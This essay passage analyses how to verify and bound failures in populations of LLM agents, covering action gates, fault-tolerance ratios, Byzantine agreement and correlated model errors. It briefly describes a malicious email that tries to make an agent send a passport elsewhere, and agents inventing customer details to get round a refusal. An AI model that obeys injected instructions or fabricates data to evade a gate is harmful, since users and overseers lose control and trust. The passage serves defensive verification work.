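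In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the agency's motive or the trick in the email.

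The agent can split the €2,000 between payments in any way, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within the limit. These guarantees hold for any agent, but they depend on accurate descriptions of what the tools do. The hotel ratings come from a language model that both parties agreed on in advance, so the proof guarantees that the hotel's recorded rating is 7, but the hotel may still not be good.

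A gate can enforce simpler rules without asking the agent for proofs, but neither approach ensures that the agent finishes its task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a gate stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented customer details to get round a refusal. The study tested only two models on one benchmark, and agents did much better with ContrAgent on SOPBench.

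Proofs and gates are also only as good as the contract they use. The survey reports that language models correctly translated about 86% of requirements into temporal logic, the kind of formula ContrAgent uses, when people helped resolve ambiguities, and 44% without that help. ContrAgent's contracts were drafted with a language model, and people reviewed them before use.

Testing can cover parts of a contract that no program can check exactly, but it takes many runs when violations must be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's chance of a violation is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent runs with no violations. For 0.001%, the level that 1,000 agents would need in the earlier example, they need about 300,000. The runs must also resemble the agent's real work, and a new model version requires new tests.

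## Allowing for agents that break the rules

Gates and contracts leave agents fewer ways to misbehave, but in a large population some will still find a way past a gate, approve code they should have rejected, or stop halfway through a job. To allow for these agents, engineers keep one template for agents that follow the rules, add a second for agents that don't, and prove that the property holds as long as the number or share of faulty agents stays within a limit, called a *fault bound*.

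### A second template for faulty agents

*Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) adds faults to a template and checks whether populations of any size can tolerate a given share of faulty agents. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) computes the tolerable share, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. Its faulty template can do everything the normal one can, plus certain faulty actions. An agent counts as faulty from its first faulty action onwards, and the property being verified has to hold only for the other agents.

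For a fixed n, the method builds a system of n agents that could all fail. It then labels states with the smallest share of agents that must fail before the property breaks. If the property is already broken in a state, the label is the share of agents that have failed so far. The method then works backwards, giving each earlier state the smallest label among the states that can follow it, so the starting state's label is the smallest share that can cause a violation.

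To cover every n, the procedure repeats this for each size up to a cutoff or a user-chosen number d, whichever is larger, and keeps the smallest result. If it can't find a cutoff, it stops without a result. Kouvaros and colleagues tried it on three systems.

| System | Fault | Property | Cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains sharing a tunnel | A train stays in the tunnel when it should have left. | A train in the tunnel knows that no other train is there. | 3 | 33% |
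| Robots carrying an object | A robot picks the wrong direction. | Every non-faulty robot always moves towards the target. | 2 | 50% |
| Robots keeping together | A robot fails to turn when it should. | Every non-faulty robot knows it will be near at least two others again and again. | 4 | 33% |

The ratio in the last column is the smallest share of faulty agents at which the procedure found a violation, so the trains' ratio of 33% means that one faulty train in three is already too many. The theorem guarantees tolerance only for shares below the ratio minus 1/d. Kouvaros and colleagues set d equal to the cutoff, so the theorem guarantees no tolerance for the trains (33% − 33%) or the carrying robots (50% − 50%), and tolerance only below about 8% for the third system (33% − 25%).

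For the trains, zero is probably the right answer. If one stuck train can cause a violation among three trains, it can also cause one among 300 while the extra trains wait outside, even though it is then only a third of 1% of the population.

Even the 8% needs a further argument, because the theorem as stated fails for some systems. Suppose that bad code goes live once two agents have each forged an approval, however many agents there are. With a cutoff below 10 and d = 10, the smallest harmful share of forgers the procedure finds is two in ten, or 20%, so the theorem would imply that every share below 10% is safe. But in a population of 1,000, two forgers are 0.2%, and the code still goes live. The published proof, which is a sketch, assumes that the cutoff stays valid when the share of faulty agents is limited. With a limit of 0.2%, a system of ten agents can't contain any faulty agents,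 so checking it doesn't show what two could do.

When a fixed number of faulty agents can violate a property, it is safer to limit them by number than by share of the population. A system with at most one faulty agent and any number of others can be described as one copy of one template and n copies of another, which some cutoff theorems can handle. For the shared file in Token Coherence, the tolerable number is zero, because one agent that writes without an upgrade can create a second writer. Shares are more natural for properties that depend on majorities.

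### Why agreement needs 3t + 1 processes

The best-known fault bound is about agreement. One process sends an order to the rest, and all the honest processes must act on the same order. If the sender is honest, they must act on the order it sent. Up to t processes may do anything at all, including sending different messages to different processes. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that without signed messages, agreement requires at least 3t + 1 processes in total.

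Three processes can't be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what A said. B hears "deploy" from A, but C reports that A told it to wait. Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. If C is the liar, then A is honest and B has to follow its order, so B must deploy whenever it receives these two messages. For the same reason, C must wait whenever A tells it to wait and B reports "deploy". But if A is the liar and sends each of them a different order, B deploys and C waits, even though both are honest. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can stay consistent with what it has already told each process.

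With a fourth process D, the three receivers can compare what A told each of them and follow the majority. If A is honest, at most one of the three reports is false, so the majority is right. If A is the liar, the other three report truthfully, so they all see the same majority.

For larger t, 3t processes can be split into three groups of t. If they could reach agreement, so could three processes that each simulated one group, which is impossible when one of the three is faulty. With signatures, C can't forge an order from A, and the limit no longer applies.

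*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design in which several language models validate a decision together, describes the classical theory as assuming independent faults and rightly warns that this assumption is unsafe for models from one family. But the theorem itself assumes only that at most t processes are faulty, for whatever reason. People use the independence assumption when they argue that t is large enough.

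Agreement also doesn't make the answer right. Ten agents that all misread an invoice in the same way will agree perfectly.

### Ten agents with the same weights

Ten agents can reach agreement despite three faulty ones, since 10 = 3 × 3 + 1. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of failing on any given input. If they fail independently, the probability that more than three fail is

1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3,

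which is about 0.1%. If they share weights and all fail on the same inputs, it is 5%, or about fifty times as high.

But correlation also makes it less likely that any agent fails on a given input. With independent faults, at least one of the ten agents fails on 40% of inputs, compared with 5% when faults are fully shared. The average number of faulty agents per input is 0.5 in both cases. Shared weights are therefore an advantage for a property that a single faulty agent can break, but a serious problem for one that relies on most agents being sound.

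Adding agents doesn't solve the problem of shared faults. With 31 agents and a bound of t = 10 faulty agents, independent faults would exceed the bound on fewer than one in five million inputs, but fully shared faults would still exceed it on 5% of inputs.

Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for the middle ground,

P = (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p,

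where p is the failure rate of one agent, P_ind is the system's failure rate with independent agents, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. The paper concludes that eleven agents with p = 5% can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million. That must be a slip in the algebra, because at ρ = 0.99 the formula gives a failure rate of almost 5%. To reach 3.4 in a million, ρ would have to be below 0.0001.

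The formula also covers only one kind of correlation, in which the agents either all share one outcome or act independently. In the third row of the table below, four agents picked at random fail together on 12.5% of inputs and none fail on the rest, so each agent still fails 5% of the time.

| How ten agents fail | Correlation between two agents | At least one fails | More than three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
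| Independently | 0 | 40% | 0.1% |
| Sometimes all share one outcome, otherwise independently | 0.30 | 30% | 1.6% |
| Always exactly four together | 0.30 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All together | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The two middle rows have the same failure rate and correlation, but failures exceed the bound eight times as often in one as in the other. Knowing how often each agent fails, and how often each pair fails together, is therefore not enough to establish that t = 3 is safe. Full correlation is also not the worst case.

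### How often models fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran the most direct test of shared weights in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to the other, and ordinary code checked whether each had met its contract. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of Mistral Small 24B, one copy failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%.

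Independent agents with these rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, and at least one would fail on 62%. The two copies actually both failed on 36.3%, and at least one failed on 40.3%, so both effects in the ten-agent calculation showed up. On 90% of the tasks where either copy failed, both did. This overlap fell to 74% when the second agent was a smaller model from the same company, and to 79% when it was a model from another company. The smaller model was weaker and failed more often on its own, so the 74% doesn't mean that it was more independent.

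Some failures may have spread through the handoff. But when copies worked in parallel, without seeing each other's output, their failures still overlapped by 83–85%. The models were small and failed often, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

Most of the other evidence is about models that judge or answer questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong about 51 items and all nine were right about 290. If models with those error rates had erred independently, they would almost never all have been wrong about the same item, and they would all have been right about only 29. Variation in difficulty, measured by how much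 people disagreed about each item, explained little of this overlap.

More accurate models can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For five open-weight models that were right only 66% of the time, the average was 0.20.

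*SynthAVE* (2026) measured correlations among 21 configurations of models that checked labels for online shopping. The table compares results within and between families.

| Measurement | Same model or family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues: both agents fail, when either does | 90% (same model) | 79% |
| SynthAVE: correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues: correlation of errors, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

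In the last row, "same family" means different Gemini models, so it doesn't measure what happens when agents share exactly the same weights.

An earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined whether models also give the *same* wrong answer, which matters when agents vote. It used multiple-choice results for 349 models from one leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. These figures don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time.

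*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is weaker evidence because the paper defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot.

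### Whether mixing models helps

If copies of one model fail together, using several models may solve the problem, depending on how many there are. Suppose ten agents run on several models, all copies of a model fail together on 5% of inputs, and the models fail independently.

| Models | Agents per model | More than three agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 5.2% |
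| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1 each | 0.1% |

Two models are worse than one, because either can exceed the bound alone. Three don't help either, because when 3t + 1 agents run on three models, at least one model has at least t + 1 of them, and its failure alone exceeds the bound. It takes at least four models to survive the complete failure of any one.

Four different models are unlikely to fail independently. If we assume a correlation of 0.4 between models, close to the figures for frontier models, the *Six Sigma* formula raises the 1.4% to 2.8%, which is lower than 5% but still far above 0.1%.

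A model that adds independence may also add errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open-weight ones, the panel's votes carried about as much information as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9 for the frontier models alone. But the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The number of independent judges describes how uncertain an average is, so it would be wrong to substitute 3.8 for n in the 3t + 1 bound.

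In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals. A majority vote was wrong in one of 90 runs, and the best model alone in none. They also point out that the vote-counting step can fail. A 5% failure rate there would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the second-best model. More voters could reduce the other errors, but the system would still fail at least 5% of the time.

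How much a new model adds to the proof depends on the template. If a gate holds every agent to the same nondeterministic template, a new model adds no templates. If the templates record what each model does, every model needs its own, and the number of team compositions to check multiplies. The same applies to templates for faulty agents. A template that allows any behavior covers the faults of all models, but a narrow one, such as "may get stuck but never lies", requires evidence that each model fails only in that way.

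Each model's measured failure rates could sometimes be used directly in a proof for every n. The procedure in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) handles several templates with probabilities and any number of agents from each. But the problem is undecidable in general, so the procedure sometimes gives no verdict, and Lomuscio and Pirovano know of no cutoffs for systems with probabilities.

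Mixing models makes the most sense when a gate already enforces one template and there are at least four models of about equal quality.

### What to measure before claiming a bound

Let F be the number of faulty agents. A proof with a fault bound shows that if F ≤ t, then φ holds. It follows that

P(φ fails) ≤ P(F > t).

The proof does not help determine the value on the right. It would be just as valid if every agent failed every day. Finding that value requires measuring how often F exceeds t, and single-agent failure rates are not enough for that.

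The simplest way to measure how often more than t agents fail together is to give them all the same inputs and count. As with a single agent's violations, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean results, here meaning inputs on which no more than t agents fail. The inputs must all be different, because repeating one mostly gives the same result. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of nine chemicals, and all seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came from a single chemical.

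When running all the agents together is too expensive, testers may have to work from smaller groups. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a guaranteed minimum for how often all the agents succeed together. They use the success rates of pairs and triples, without assuming anything else about how the agents' failures are related. Four agents all succeeded together on 53% of tasks, but the minimum computed from single agents and pairs was only 25%. Adding triples raised it to 41%.

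Filling the gap with a standard statistical model can produce false guarantees. One simulation used three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted the model exactly, but who all succeeded together less often than it predicted. The model's 95% guarantee was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000 tasks, because the extra data narrowed its margin of error around the wrong number.

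The faults counted in the test must also match those in the proof. An agent that requests a forbidden operation isn't faulty in this sense if the gate rejects it, whereas one that approves bad code may be. In the model of Kouvaros and colleagues, an agent that has failed once counts as faulty for good. An agent that fails on 5% of jobs has a 99% chance of at least one failure in a hundred jobs, so a bound on the number of faulty agents may hold for each job but be far exceeded over a month. A proof that lets agents recover would need a faulty template that includes a transition back to correct behavior.

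Agents with different weights can still all fail at once because of a bug in a common harness, a stale document that they all read, or an outage at their model provider. Tests on saved inputs with a working harness would miss all three.

The mix of inputs matters too, because an average failure rate of 5% may include one type of task on which the agents nearly always fail. Testing on ordinary inputs also doesn't measure how agents respond to an attacker. Someone who finds an email that makes one agent break the rules can send it to every other agent with the same weights, however rarely such emails turn up by chance.
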